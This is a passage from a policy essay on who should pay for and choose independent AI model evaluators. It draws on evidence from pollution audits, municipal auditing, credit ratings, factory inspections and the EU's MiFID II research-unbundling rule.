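Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, propose using imagined disasters to make up for the missing data. Every year, the US Treasury describes a terrorist attack in detail and requires insurers to estimate their losses from it. In the 2026 exercise, terrorists blow up a cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider with malware. The terrorism insurance programme that runs these exercises costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. A version for AI would help insurers estimate the losses from a disaster, but they would still need evaluators to tell them whether a model could cause one.

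Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, think verification has to come before insurance. They write that insurers have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic risks, and that licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs) would provide one. Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes IVOs. If Freedman and Hadfield are right, someone other than insurers will have to pay for evaluations until the insurance market develops.

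### Getting access to the model

Most customers can test only the product they're sold. They can't see how the developer trained it or what its staff use internally, and only a very large customer could bargain for more access. An insurer has more leverage because it can refuse to cover a developer that won't give evaluators access. If insurance were compulsory, the developer would have to satisfy at least one insurer, so evaluators might get access without a separate law granting it.

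Without a legal requirement, the richest developers could go uninsured. Trout estimated in 2025 that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each survive a $20 billion liability. Even with a requirement, developers might easily evade it if they could set up their own insurers, known as captives, so Trout would ban pure captives.

A developer could also choose the insurer that scrutinised it least. Trout would prefer a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its clients). *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), by Dattani with Trout and Kvist of AIUC, proposes a mutual that would enforce safety standards, review incidents and pool money for research. Because each developer would help pay for the others' accidents, it would have a reason to want them evaluated strictly. But the developers would also own the organisation that paid their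 evaluators.

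## Does the payer influence what the evaluator reports?

The best evidence on whether evaluators go easy on the companies that hire them comes from other fields, where researchers have compared auditors' reports with the truth or with someone else's report on the same subject. In most of these fields, the client chooses and pays the auditor. Under a levy, AI developers would still pay but would no longer choose their evaluator, so the levy's value depends on whether payment or choice causes the bias.

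### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the factory and the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with a different system. It covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, in 2009 and 2010.

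The researchers picked about half the plants at random and made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, about $950, from a central pool.
- They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits.
- In the second year, they paid accurate auditors more. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

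The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges took readings at a sample of these plants too, so the researchers could measure false reporting under both systems.

Under the old system, auditors often reported that plants met pollution limits when they did not. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59 per cent did according to the colleges' readings. Auditors also placed 73 per cent of plants just below the limit, where the colleges found only 19 per cent. Across all pollutants, auditors overstated the share of readings within the limits by 28.8 percentage points. The new system cut this overstatement to 5.4 points, a fall of about 80 per cent.

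In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more pollution at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them, so the improvement can't be due to better auditors.

Factories responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, accounted for most of the fall. The improvement was clear for water pollution but not for air pollution, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report for one of the study's funders, also gives preliminary results from a separate test that raised government inspections from two a year to four. The extra inspections led to more citations but no significant fall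 in pollution.

The old system already had several safeguards that people now propose for developer-paid AI evaluators. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports. But the regulator thought the reports were useless and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory would have cost roughly 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping measurements. Many of the most reputable auditors told the researchers they had cut back or left the business because they couldn't do accurate work profitably. Accreditation for AI evaluators could fail in the same way if the accrediting body never repeated any of their tests.

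The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together because they had too few plants to test each one separately. The new fee was also nearly twice the old one. The researchers doubt that payment from a central pool would have worked alone, because a plant that could still choose its auditor would look for a lenient one. They also doubt that random assignment would have been enough if the fee had not covered the cost of an honest audit.

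Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus. When the bonus began in 2010, reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, after allowing for earlier trends. But all the auditors in the new system became eligible at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump.

Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment and preset fees, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. The pooled funds that people propose for AI have a similar design. The experiment supports that design as a whole, but the size of the effect probably won't carry over to AI. Another team can check a pollution reading within days using the same instruments, whereas many conclusions about frontier models, such as whether a developer monitors its agents well enough, depend on judgement. The researchers also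 raised the money for the pool themselves, so the experiment didn't test whether auditors stay honest when the companies they audit fund the pool together.

### Italian mayors and their auditors

A reform in Italy provides better evidence on the effect of choosing the auditor, because it changed who chose auditors but not the rules on their pay. Italian municipalities must have an outside accountant review their budgets. This auditor also advises them on matters such as tax collection. Mayors used to control the appointment. From December 2012, a government computer drew a name at random from a public list whenever an auditor's three-year term ended. National rules continued to set minimum and maximum pay, which left mayors little discretion over the amount.

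The terms ended at different times, so some municipalities got a randomly drawn auditor up to three years before others. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) used data on 5,603 municipalities from 2007 to 2015 to compare the change in those that had switched with the change over the same period in those that had not yet switched, a method called difference-in-differences. With a randomly drawn auditor, municipalities increased their debt repayments by 9 per cent and their net budget surplus by 8 per cent. They did this without cutting spending, by collecting over 20 per cent more property tax, mainly from property that had previously escaped it.

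The hope of reappointment seems to have made the old auditors lenient. Before the reform, 57 per cent of them got a second term, and the law allowed no more than two. The reform had a larger effect where the last auditor the mayor chose had been in a first term and could still hope for a second. Personal ties also mattered. Of the old auditors, 31 per cent lived in the municipality they audited and 7 per cent shared a surname with a local politician. The improvement came from places where the new auditor lived at least an hour away. This supports Chiodo's worry that evaluators who work inside an AI company will become too friendly with its staff.

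The study is limited as evidence about reporting because it measured the municipalities' finances, not the accuracy of the auditors' reports. Almost 14,000 new auditors also joined the list after the reform, and they accounted for most of the improvement in small municipalities. But larger municipalities, which could receive only auditors with earlier municipal experience, also improved, so the new auditors can't be the whole explanation.

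Italy also had more than 150,000 registered accountants, far more than there are qualified AI evaluators. Vannutelli found that the benefits of the reform grew with the auditor's expertise. Assigning AI evaluators at random, without regard to their skills, could lose much of the benefit of making them independent.

### Bond ratings before and after 1974

Credit-rating agencies assess how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors originally paid for the ratings, but the agencies later switched to charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in July 1974, so for four years the two agencies rated the same bonds for different payers.

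*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared Moody's and Standard & Poor's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's charged issuers throughout, so its ratings served as a benchmark that would also reflect any general change in the bond market. While investors paid Standard & Poor's, it rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. The difference disappeared after Standard & Poor's started charging issuers.

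Standard & Poor's ratings rose by an average of about 20 per cent of a rating category, according to Jiang and colleagues. The increase lowered the interest on a bond by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, which saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974. The change was modest and doesn't establish which ratings were right, since the agency could have been too harsh before. But ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or had lower credit quality. If the agency had just been correcting excessive caution, there would be less reason to expect the increase to depend on fees.

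The change in payment also gave issuers more control. A company that pays for its rating can refuse to hire the agency again, which it couldn't do when investors were the customers. Jiang and colleagues attribute the higher ratings to issuers' greater bargaining power. Their study is therefore evidence against letting a developer choose and pay its evaluator, but not necessarily against a levy.

Issuers still paid for most ratings when the agencies gave top marks to securities built from American home loans, many of which failed in the 2008 financial crisis. The agencies also underestimated how far house prices could fall across the country at once, so the conflict of interest was not the only cause. But Duflo and colleagues cite research by Griffin and Tang on one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which bundle many debts for sale. The team that monitored existing ratings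 judged these products more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them, and the size of their disagreement predicted later downgrades. Money from issuers supported both teams, but they faced different commercial pressures.

The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) argues that charging issuers produces a stronger and less biased signal than charging investors. It notes that even among mortgage securities, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. This shows that the agencies could rank the securities by risk, but not that they set the ratings at the right level. An AI evaluator could likewise rank five models correctly from safest to most dangerous and still be wrong to call all five safe.

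### Investors can want flattering ratings too

Ratings can be lenient even when their users pay for them. Regulators often let financial companies hold less capital against highly rated bonds, so an investor who wants the higher interest on a risky bond may prefer an agency that rates it generously. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields.

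The study is a draft and covers only one agency, but the incentive it describes could easily arise in AI. Suppose a regulator let banks use only models that had passed an independent evaluation. A bank that wanted to use a cheap model would have a reason to pay an evaluator likely to pass it. An insurer with enough money at stake has more reason to want an accurate evaluation.

Ownership can also bias a rating. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) examines two shareholders, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, which together owned about 23.5 per cent of Moody's between 2001 and 2010. It finds that Moody's gave more favourable ratings than Standard & Poor's to the bonds of companies in which these shareholders had important investments. Rules for AI evaluators that cover only fees would miss this kind of conflict.

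A long relationship with a client may make an evaluator more lenient, even when the type of payer is the same. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with longer relationships with a rating agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies, but did not default less often. One possible explanation is that they had learned how to present information to the agency. An AI developer that worked with the same evaluator for years could learn which tests the evaluator relied on and prepare its models for them.

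### Company accounts and factory inspections

Listed companies have long paid the accountants who audit them, but research on how fees affect audit quality is mixed. Some studies have linked large consulting fees to more flattering accounts. Others have found that auditors who earned such fees were no less willing to warn that a client might fail.

Audit fees are hard to interpret because a large fee may have opposite effects. It can make the auditor afraid of losing the client, but it can also pay for more thorough work. Companies with complicated accounts also need bigger audits and have more opportunities to make mistakes. Comparing high and low fees is also weak evidence of what would happen if someone else paid, because nearly all the companies compared choose and pay their own auditors. The American reforms after Enron's collapse didn't provide that evidence either, because they restricted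 the other services that auditors could sell to their clients but left the companies paying. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but that the reforms did not include this requirement.

Factory inspections allow a more direct comparison of payers. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 inspections of working conditions at almost 6,000 suppliers to large brands, all conducted by the same auditing firm. Sometimes the supplier paid for the inspection and sometimes the brand did, and inspectors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid.

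Since one firm did all the inspections, suppliers can't have produced this result by hiring a more lenient firm. But the researchers did not assign the payers at random, and suppliers willing to pay for an inspection may run better factories. Short and colleagues also found that inspectors reported fewer violations when the team included someone who had inspected the factory before, or when it had less experience or training. An AI developer could meet every rule about fees and still get a lenient report from an inexperienced team.

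### When reputation works

Supporters of client fees reply that an evaluator's reputation is its main asset. If investors stop trusting a rating agency, issuers have no reason to buy its ratings. Similarly, an AI evaluator could lose all its clients if it passed a model that soon afterwards helped someone carry out an attack, which would cost it much more than losing one contract. Developers also want evaluators that outsiders trust, because a favourable report from anyone else is worth little.

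Some evidence supports this argument. Mählmann found that investors paid less for the bonds of companies that had long relationships with their rating agencies, so they weren't simply trusting the ratings. A large failure can also ruin an evaluator's reputation. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, lost its clients and stopped auditing public companies in 2002, but only after Enron's investors had lost their money.

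Reputation works best when mistakes soon become obvious, which is a problem for evaluations of rare disasters. If a model has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a catastrophe and an evaluator wrongly calls it safe, there is about a 90 per cent chance that no catastrophe will expose the mistake within ten years. The evaluator could build an excellent record in that time.

The payer's influence also depends on whose opinion matters to the evaluator. In Gujarat, factories chose the auditors, so an auditor could gain business from a reputation for leniency. Frontier developers face more public attention than textile factories, and the best-known AI evaluators would lose a lot if they appeared lenient. This should prevent crude falsification, but it is less likely to prevent subtler leniency, which outsiders will seldom notice.

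### FrontierMath and other disputes in AI

The best-known funding dispute in AI evaluation concerns FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing models. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved slightly more than 25 per cent of them. Earlier models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had solved less than 2 per cent, according to Fortune (2025). Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, did not disclose OpenAI's funding until the o3 announcement. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that the more than 60 mathematicians who helped write the problems had apparently not known about the funding either.

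Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, admitted in a reply to the LessWrong forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that the contract had "specifically prevented" Epoch from disclosing its funder. It had also prevented Epoch from saying that OpenAI could see much of the dataset. Besiroglu said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes its arrangement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. It has access to them and their solutions, except for a set that Epoch withholds to check models independently. Epoch is free to test any model and publish the results. But in January 2025, *bruce's Shortform*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cited the project's lead as saying that the withheld set didn't exist yet. So Epoch couldn't have used it to check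 o3's score when OpenAI announced it.

The dispute did not establish that OpenAI had trained o3 on the problems or that Epoch had changed a result to please OpenAI, so it is weak evidence that payment softens findings. It does show that a payer can obtain other advantages through a contract, in this case ownership of the test, access to most of the answers and secrecy about the payment. If OpenAI had paid into a common fund, it would have had no contract with Epoch in which to ask for these advantages. Disclosure from the beginning would also have helped, since readers could have treated the score with more caution.

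Other disputes concern evaluators' access to models and their right to publish. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers have withheld details of their models from evaluators and given them very little time to work. They also note that evaluators whom a developer invites but doesn't pay can face limits on what they report, as METR did in the Hugging Face inquiry.

These disputes do not show whether developer-paid evaluators find fewer problems than others do. Finding out would require evaluators with different funders to test the same version of a model with the same access. Comparing their published reports would be misleading, because a developer might pay for evaluations of its riskier models and leave donors to fund the rest.

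An experiment like Gujarat's would be difficult with so few frontier developers, since even 473 plants were too few to test the changes separately. Researchers could assign individual tests at random instead of whole companies. For example, a second team could repeat a random fifth of outside evaluations, or about 33 of the 166 or so that *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* counted. If the second team found more problems where the developer had paid the original evaluator, that would be much better evidence than a dispute over one contract.

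### Paying and choosing compared

The table shows which parts of the arrangement differed in each of the four main comparisons.

| Setting | Difference in who paid | Difference in who chose | Other differences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat pollution audits | Plants or a central pool | Plants or a random draw | Higher fees, repeat readings and accuracy bonuses | About 80 per cent fewer false reports of compliance under the new system |
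| Italian municipal audits | None | Mayors or a random draw | New auditors, and almost no second terms | Higher surpluses and debt repayments with a random draw |
| Standard & Poor's ratings | Investors or issuers | Issuers gained the power to withhold business | None that also affected Moody's ratings | Higher ratings when issuers paid |
| Factory inspections | Brands or suppliers | Possibly some, but always within one auditing firm | Suppliers that pay may run better factories | Fewer reported violations when suppliers paid |

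The power to choose the evaluator probably causes more of the bias than the payment itself. The strongest evidence comes from Italy, where auditors became more effective when mayors could no longer choose them, even though the pay rules stayed the same. In Gujarat and at Standard & Poor's, payment and choice changed together, so those results fit either explanation. The factory inspections suggest that payment has some effect of its own, but they are weaker evidence because the payers weren't randomly assigned. These findings don't establish exactly how much of the bias comes from each.

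Changing who chooses the evaluator wouldn't fix every problem with payment. If the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work, the evaluator will skip tests, and a contract can let the payer control what the evaluator discloses. But if an outside body chooses the evaluator, sets an adequate fee and protects the evaluator's right to publish, there is little evidence that it also needs to stop the developer from paying. A system like Britain's skilled-person reviews, in which the regulator can choose the expert and the firm pays, could therefore remove much of the bias without a common fund.

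Donor funding therefore solves less of the problem than it seems to. Even when a donor pays its staff, an evaluator that hopes the developer will invite it back is in much the same position as an Italian auditor in a first term who hopes to be reappointed.

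## What happened to coverage when European fund managers had to pay for research

Changing who pays can also change which companies anyone examines. The fullest evidence comes from investment research, in which analysts study listed companies, forecast their earnings and recommend buying or selling their shares. In January 2018, a European rule began requiring the fund managers who use this research to pay for it separately from their trades. The number of analysts covering European companies then fell by roughly 6 to 10 per cent relative to the number covering North American companies. Researchers still disagree about whether small companies lost more coverage than large ones.

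### How trades paid for research

In finance, the sell side consists of the brokers and banks that carry out trades and employ most of the analysts who publish research. The buy side consists of fund managers, who invest other people's money and use the sell side's trading and research services.

Before 2018, fund managers rarely paid brokers cash for research. Instead, they sent brokers trades at commissions high enough to cover both the trading and the research. Columbia Business School's *Unbundling of Analyst Research* (2020) describes the research as a "freebie" that came with trading. It was free to the managers, but their investors paid for it because the commissions came out of the funds. Lang, Pinto and Sul (2019) point out in *MiFID II unbundling and sell side analyst research* that these investors couldn't separate the cost of research from the cost of trading, so they couldn't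 judge whether either was good value.

This system, called bundling, solved the problem of funding research, which is hard to keep private and so is close to a public good. In *The Effects of MiFID II on Sell-Side Analysts, Buy-Side Analysts, and Firms*, Fang, Hope and colleagues (2020) therefore expected the market for research to shrink without bundling. Bundling also let brokers offer "waterfront" coverage of nearly every company in an industry, even if research on some of them brought in little business.

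But bundling created a conflict of interest, because brokers used research to win trades. A manager should send each trade to the broker that offers the fund's investors the best terms. Free research gave the manager a reason to choose a broker that charged those investors more. Independent research firms, which had no trading commissions to subsidise their work, struggled to compete.

Brokers also had a reason to produce more research than clients needed. *MiFID II research unbundling* (Amzallag, Guagliano and Lo Passo, 2021), a working paper from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), cites an estimate that the 15 largest global investment banks sent out more than 40,000 research notes a week and that clients opened fewer than 5 per cent of them.

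The second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive, or MiFID II, ended bundling when it took effect on 3 January 2018. Brokers had to price research and trading separately. A fund manager could buy research with its own money or charge its clients through a research payment account, with a budget agreed in advance. Either way, the manager had to assess the quality of the research and show that it wasn't a disguised reward for sending trades to the broker.

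### One €10 million trade

In a hypothetical example, the manager of a €2 billion fund asks a broker to buy €10 million of shares. Under the old system, the broker charges a commission of 0.15 per cent, or €15,000. The trade accounts for €5,000 of that and the broker's research for €10,000, but the bill shows only the total. Under the new rule, the broker charges €5,000 for the trade and sells its research separately. Managers usually pay for research by the year, so the table shows this trade's share of the yearly price and assumes the price stays the same at first.

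| | Before 2018 | From 2018, if the manager pays | From 2018, if clients pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission taken from the fund | €15,000 | €5,000 | €5,000 |
| Separate payment for research | None | €10,000 from the manager's profits | €10,000 from a research payment account |
| Total cost to the fund's investors | €15,000 | €5,000 | €15,000 |
| Who can see the price of research | Nobody, because it has no separate price | Manager and broker | Manager, broker and investors |

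If the manager makes 100 such trades a year, the research costs €1 million. Under the old system, an investor with €10,000 in the fund pays €5 of that a year, or 0.05 per cent of their investment, which few would notice. But if the manager has to pay and its annual profit before research is €3 million, the same research would take a third of it. If it buys from ten brokers at €100,000 each, it can save €300,000 by dropping three, and it will probably start with those whose reports duplicate the others'.

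Real managers mostly faced this second situation. According to Risk Control Limited's *The impact of MiFID II on SME and fixed income investment research* (2020), a study for the European Commission, almost all large managers chose to pay for research themselves. Competition was already pushing down their fees, and they didn't want to show clients a new charge. Dividing the cost between clients was also complicated, since a manager often makes one large trade for several funds. Some medium-sized firms ran out of time to set up the accounts. The firms that charged clients were mostly small and felt unable to absorb the cost.

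Demand for research then fell. The average manager's budget for outside research on shares dropped by 20 to 30 per cent between 2017 and 2019, and the largest managers cut theirs by 30 to 40 per cent. In the example, a 30 per cent cut would reduce the broker's research income from €10,000 to €7,000. Spending on research into small companies also fell, but by less than spending on research into large ones.

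Fund managers moved some research in-house. Fang and colleagues found that European managers employed more analysts after the rule, relative to American and Canadian managers, though the result was only marginally significant in their full sample. Managers don't have to share their in-house research with anyone, and none of the studies of coverage include it.

### How much coverage fell

Many things besides the rule could have affected research in 2018, so three teams compared European companies with North American ones, which the rule did not directly affect. All three used difference-in-differences, the method Vannutelli used to study Italian auditors.

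Fang and colleagues studied companies in 30 European countries, the United States and Canada from 2015 to early 2019. Before the rule, an average of 7.19 analysts covered each European company. Coverage then fell by 0.44 analysts, or about 6 per cent, relative to the North American companies. Guo and Mota compared EU companies with American ones in *Should information be sold separately?* (2021). In an IR Impact article, *How Mifid II has increased competition and improved research quality*, they put the fall at 7.67 per cent, using data from 2014 to 2018.

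Lang and colleagues found that coverage fell by about 10 per cent, or 15 per cent among companies that already had some. They counted only analysts who forecast quarterly earnings, which are less common in Europe than yearly forecasts, and they left out Britain. The average European company in their sample had 1.82 such analysts, so a 10 per cent fall was less than a fifth of one analyst.

In the quarterly data, European coverage had no clear trend until the last quarter of 2017, when it dropped sharply, and it stayed lower throughout 2018. American coverage hardly moved. Brokers knew by late 2017 that the rule was coming, so some probably cut coverage before it took effect. The timing makes it unlikely that something else caused the lasting drop in Europe.

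Risk Control Limited nevertheless objects to using American companies for comparison, because the American and European economies were at different points in the business cycle in 2018 and brokers do more research when investors trade more. It instead tested whether the number of forecasts per European company in 2018 was below the trend of the previous three years, and whether changes in trading and share issues could explain the difference. For companies worth more than €1 billion, forecasts fell by roughly 10 per cent in most of Europe after allowing for those changes. This result doesn't depend on a comparison with American companies, so it greatly strengthens the case that the rule reduced research on larger companies.

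The rule was not the only cause of falling coverage. Amzallag and colleagues found that the most heavily covered European companies had been losing analysts since about 2012. One possible reason is the growth of index funds, which buy every share in an index and so need little research. Lower commissions and new technology may also have contributed. Simply comparing coverage in 2012 and 2019 would therefore overstate the rule's effect.

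The data also have a flaw. Most of these studies use I/B/E/S, a commercial database of analysts' forecasts. In September 2018, its owner announced that it would hide the names of 88 contributors in the detailed records and remove forecasts from the bank UBS, and linked the decision to MiFID II. A study that counts individual analysts in those records could mistake some of these changes for lost coverage. Fang and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring coverage with the summary records, which did not change.

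### The dispute over small companies

Critics of the rule worried most about small companies, which already had few analysts. The studies reach different conclusions about these companies, partly because they make different comparisons and define "small" differently.

| Study | Comparison | Meaning of "small" | Result for small companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | American and Canadian companies | Bottom third by assets, after allowing for the number of analysts | Larger falls in coverage, and more companies losing all of it |
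| Guo and Mota | American companies | Small and mid-cap companies | Almost no change |
| Lang and colleagues | American companies | Bottom third by assets | No significant change |
| Amzallag and colleagues | Large European companies | Fewer than 250 employees, and either assets of up to €43 million or turnover of up to €50 million | Little or no fall in analysts, and no extra risk of losing all coverage |
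| Risk Control Limited | The earlier trend in the same part of Europe | Market value below €1 billion | A faster decline in 2018, but not a significant one after allowing for trading |

One reason for the disagreement is that a fall in the average number of analysts per company is a poor guide to how many companies have none. Suppose a market has ten large companies with 20 analysts each and 90 small companies with one each, for an average of 2.9. The average falls to 2.8 whether each large company loses one analyst or ten small companies lose their only one, but only the second change leaves any companies without a published forecast.

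Guo and Mota think the fall in coverage was mostly harmless because large companies, which lost 10.74 per cent of their coverage on average, had more than investors needed. The twentieth analyst covering a large company probably adds little, since 19 others can still spot a problem. But a company's only analyst may be the one outsider who studies its accounts closely and publishes the results. Losing one of two analysts also matters, because nobody is left to challenge the remaining analyst's mistakes.

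Small companies also have few analysts to lose. According to a study by Anselmi and Petrella, cited by Amzallag and colleagues, companies worth more than €3.5 billion lost about 1.55 of their 18 to 20 analysts, while those worth between €300 million and €1 billion lost 0.22 of their 4 to 5. The larger companies lost seven times as many analysts, but the proportions were much closer, at roughly 8 and 5 per cent.

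Fang and colleagues found that the share of European companies that had lost all their analysts rose from 1 per cent before the rule to 8 per cent after it. In the first year, 238 companies lost all coverage and 2,904 kept some. The 238 were smaller and younger than the others, and large investors such as pension funds owned less of them. (An earlier draft put the number that lost all coverage at 334, which still appears in Cass Business School's *Sell-side analyst coverage of European companies dropped significantly since MiFID II*.)

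Risk Control Limited, however, found no significant change in a company's chance of having any coverage in 2018. Both results can be right, because Fang and colleagues included a company only once it had an analyst, so they counted companies that lost coverage but not those that gained it for the first time. Risk Control Limited looked at all listed companies, so it counted both. According to Amzallag and colleagues, more European companies gained coverage than lost it until around the end of 2018.

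The losses were still real. Fang and colleagues counted European and North American companies in the same way, and found that 10.4 per cent of small European companies had lost all coverage after the rule, compared with 1.3 per cent of small North American ones. A company that loses its only analyst also doesn't benefit when a different company gains one.

The same loss of coverage could also count as harm to small companies or to large ones, depending on how a study defines them. Risk Control Limited would class a company worth €800 million with 1,000 employees as small, while Amzallag and colleagues would class it as large. Companies like this may have been affected most. Lang and colleagues found that the middle third of companies lost about 25 per cent of their coverage, the largest third about 13 per cent and the smallest third no significant amount. They quote an argument from a Wall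 Street Journal article that brokers can easily drop medium-sized companies, even though many kinds of investor own them.

Fang and colleagues define small companies more unusually, as those with few assets for the number of analysts who cover them. They adjusted for the number of analysts to make sure their result didn't just reflect companies with few analysts losing their last one more easily. Under this definition, some "small" companies may have had more coverage than investors needed, which Guo and Mota would expect brokers to cut.

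Amzallag and colleagues compared small European companies with large ones, but the rule affected both, so their results don't show whether small companies did worse than they would have without the rule. About 140 European companies lost all coverage in 2017 and about 270 in 2019. Small companies made up 55 per cent of the total in both years, but their number rose from about 77 to about 149.

The rule may not have caused that increase. The number of companies losing coverage had been rising since 2012, with sharp jumps before the rule existed. The latest jump came a year after the rule took effect. Amzallag and colleagues suggest that yearly contracts between brokers and fund managers could have delayed the rule's effect. Their data end in 2019, so they can't tell whether the jump was the start of a lasting change.

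Lower trading is another possible explanation for the drop in coverage. Specialist investors told Risk Control Limited that brokers cut research on small companies first when markets are weak, and trading in many small European companies fell in 2018. Western European companies worth between €50 million and €200 million normally had about ten forecasts a year, but in 2018 they had 1.4 fewer than the trend predicted. After allowing for trading and share issues, the shortfall was about 0.8 and no longer statistically significant.

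This is weak evidence that the rule did no harm to small companies. A shortfall of 0.8 forecasts out of ten would matter if it were real, and the study doesn't rule it out. Adjusting for trading may also hide part of the rule's effect, because if the rule reduced research, investors may have traded less because they knew less. Risk Control Limited used the previous year's trading to address this, but warns that the method may not fully solve the problem.

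Large Swedish fund managers began paying for research separately in 2015, when market conditions were different, so Sweden provides another test. According to Risk Control Limited's summary of their study, Pope, Tamayo and Wang found that analysts there covered fewer companies after the change and that some companies lost all coverage. The effect was greater for companies with a lower market value, which supports Fang and colleagues' findings. Sweden's early start may also explain why Risk Control Limited found no significant drop in research on small companies in Northern Europe in 2018.

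Finally, the number of analysts can stay the same while who pays them changes. If a small company loses its only analyst and sponsors research instead, a database may still show one analyst. Amzallag and colleagues couldn't separate sponsored research from other research. Surveys don't settle how common this was. Sixty-one per cent of brokers told Risk Control Limited that sponsored research on small companies had increased, but only 9 per cent of companies said they were sponsoring more.

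Surveys about coverage are just as hard to interpret. In the same study, 71 per cent of brokers said the rule had made research on small companies less available, yet the typical broker reported no change in how many small companies it covered itself. Brokers may have been repeating what they had heard about the market. Those that replied may also have cut coverage less than those that didn't, and brokers that had closed couldn't reply.

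There is good evidence that the rule caused larger companies to lose analysts. It is much less clear whether the rule left more small companies with no analyst at all. Fang and colleagues and the Swedish study give reasons to think it did, and the other studies do not show that it didn't.

### Why London's smaller companies kept their analysts

The rule seems to have affected London's two main share markets very differently. Most large companies list on the Main Market, while AIM has lighter regulation and mostly smaller companies. In *Research unbundling and market liquidity*, Fu, Jenkinson and colleagues (2023) studied 567 companies on the Main Market and 565 on AIM from 2015 to 2020.

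The average Main Market company had 9.58 analysts in the three years before the rule and 8.39 in the three years after, a fall of 12.4 per cent. On AIM, the average rose from 1.46 to 1.55. Among companies worth less than £200 million, those on AIM gained about 0.68 of an analyst relative to those on the Main Market. AIM's average rose by only 0.09, so most of that difference probably came from small Main Market companies losing analysts.

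Fu and colleagues think AIM's rules help explain this. Every AIM company must retain a nominated adviser, which assesses whether the company is suitable for the market and guides it through the rules. It must also have a broker, and about three-quarters of AIM companies use the same firm for both. Of the 161 advisers in the study, 115 published research on companies they advised. These advisers therefore had a continuing business relationship with the companies they covered, regardless of what fund managers would pay for research.

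The number of analysts at advisory firms stayed roughly constant, while other brokers covering AIM companies lost analysts. This supports the explanation, but from 2018 to 2020, 173 analysts also moved from covering Main Market companies to AIM companies, and only 76 moved the other way. Some may have moved because they faced less competition on AIM, and they could have done so without the adviser rule.

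The comparison has other weaknesses. Companies can choose which market to join, so those on AIM may differ from similar-sized companies on the Main Market in ways that affect coverage. MiFID II applied to both markets, so the study had no comparison group exempt from it. Fu and colleagues also included only companies that stayed listed throughout the six years, so they missed those that failed or left the market.

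Despite the higher average on AIM, the number of its companies with no analyst rose from 289 to 297, more than half of those in the study. These companies all had to retain an adviser, but the rules did not require the adviser to write research. On the Main Market, the number without an analyst rose from 129 to 141.

The adviser rule may have protected some coverage, but it relied on firms that the companies themselves hired, as Gujarat's factories once hired their pollution auditors.

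## What happened to research quality, and why Europe relaxed the rule

European investment research became more accurate on average after fund managers had to pay for it separately, even though fewer analysts covered each company. But Britain and the EU have since relaxed the rule, because officials worried more about how little research smaller companies were getting than about accuracy.

### More accurate forecasts

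Researchers can score analysts' forecasts by comparing the earnings per share they predict with the figure the company later publishes. If an analyst predicts €1.10 and the company earns €1.00, the forecast error is 10 per cent. Researchers also measure optimism by checking whether analysts tend to forecast too high or recommend buying too often. They look at share prices too, because a large move after a recommendation suggests that investors learned something from it.

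In their IR Impact article, Guo and Mota reported that after the rule, analysts' errors for the affected companies fell by 18.02 per cent of the earlier average. This doesn't prove that any analyst improved. Suppose five analysts cover a company, with average errors of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 per cent. Their combined average error is 20 per cent. If the least accurate analyst leaves, it drops to 17.5 per cent even if the others' work doesn't change. It would also drop to 17.5 per cent if all five stayed and each cut their errors by an eighth.

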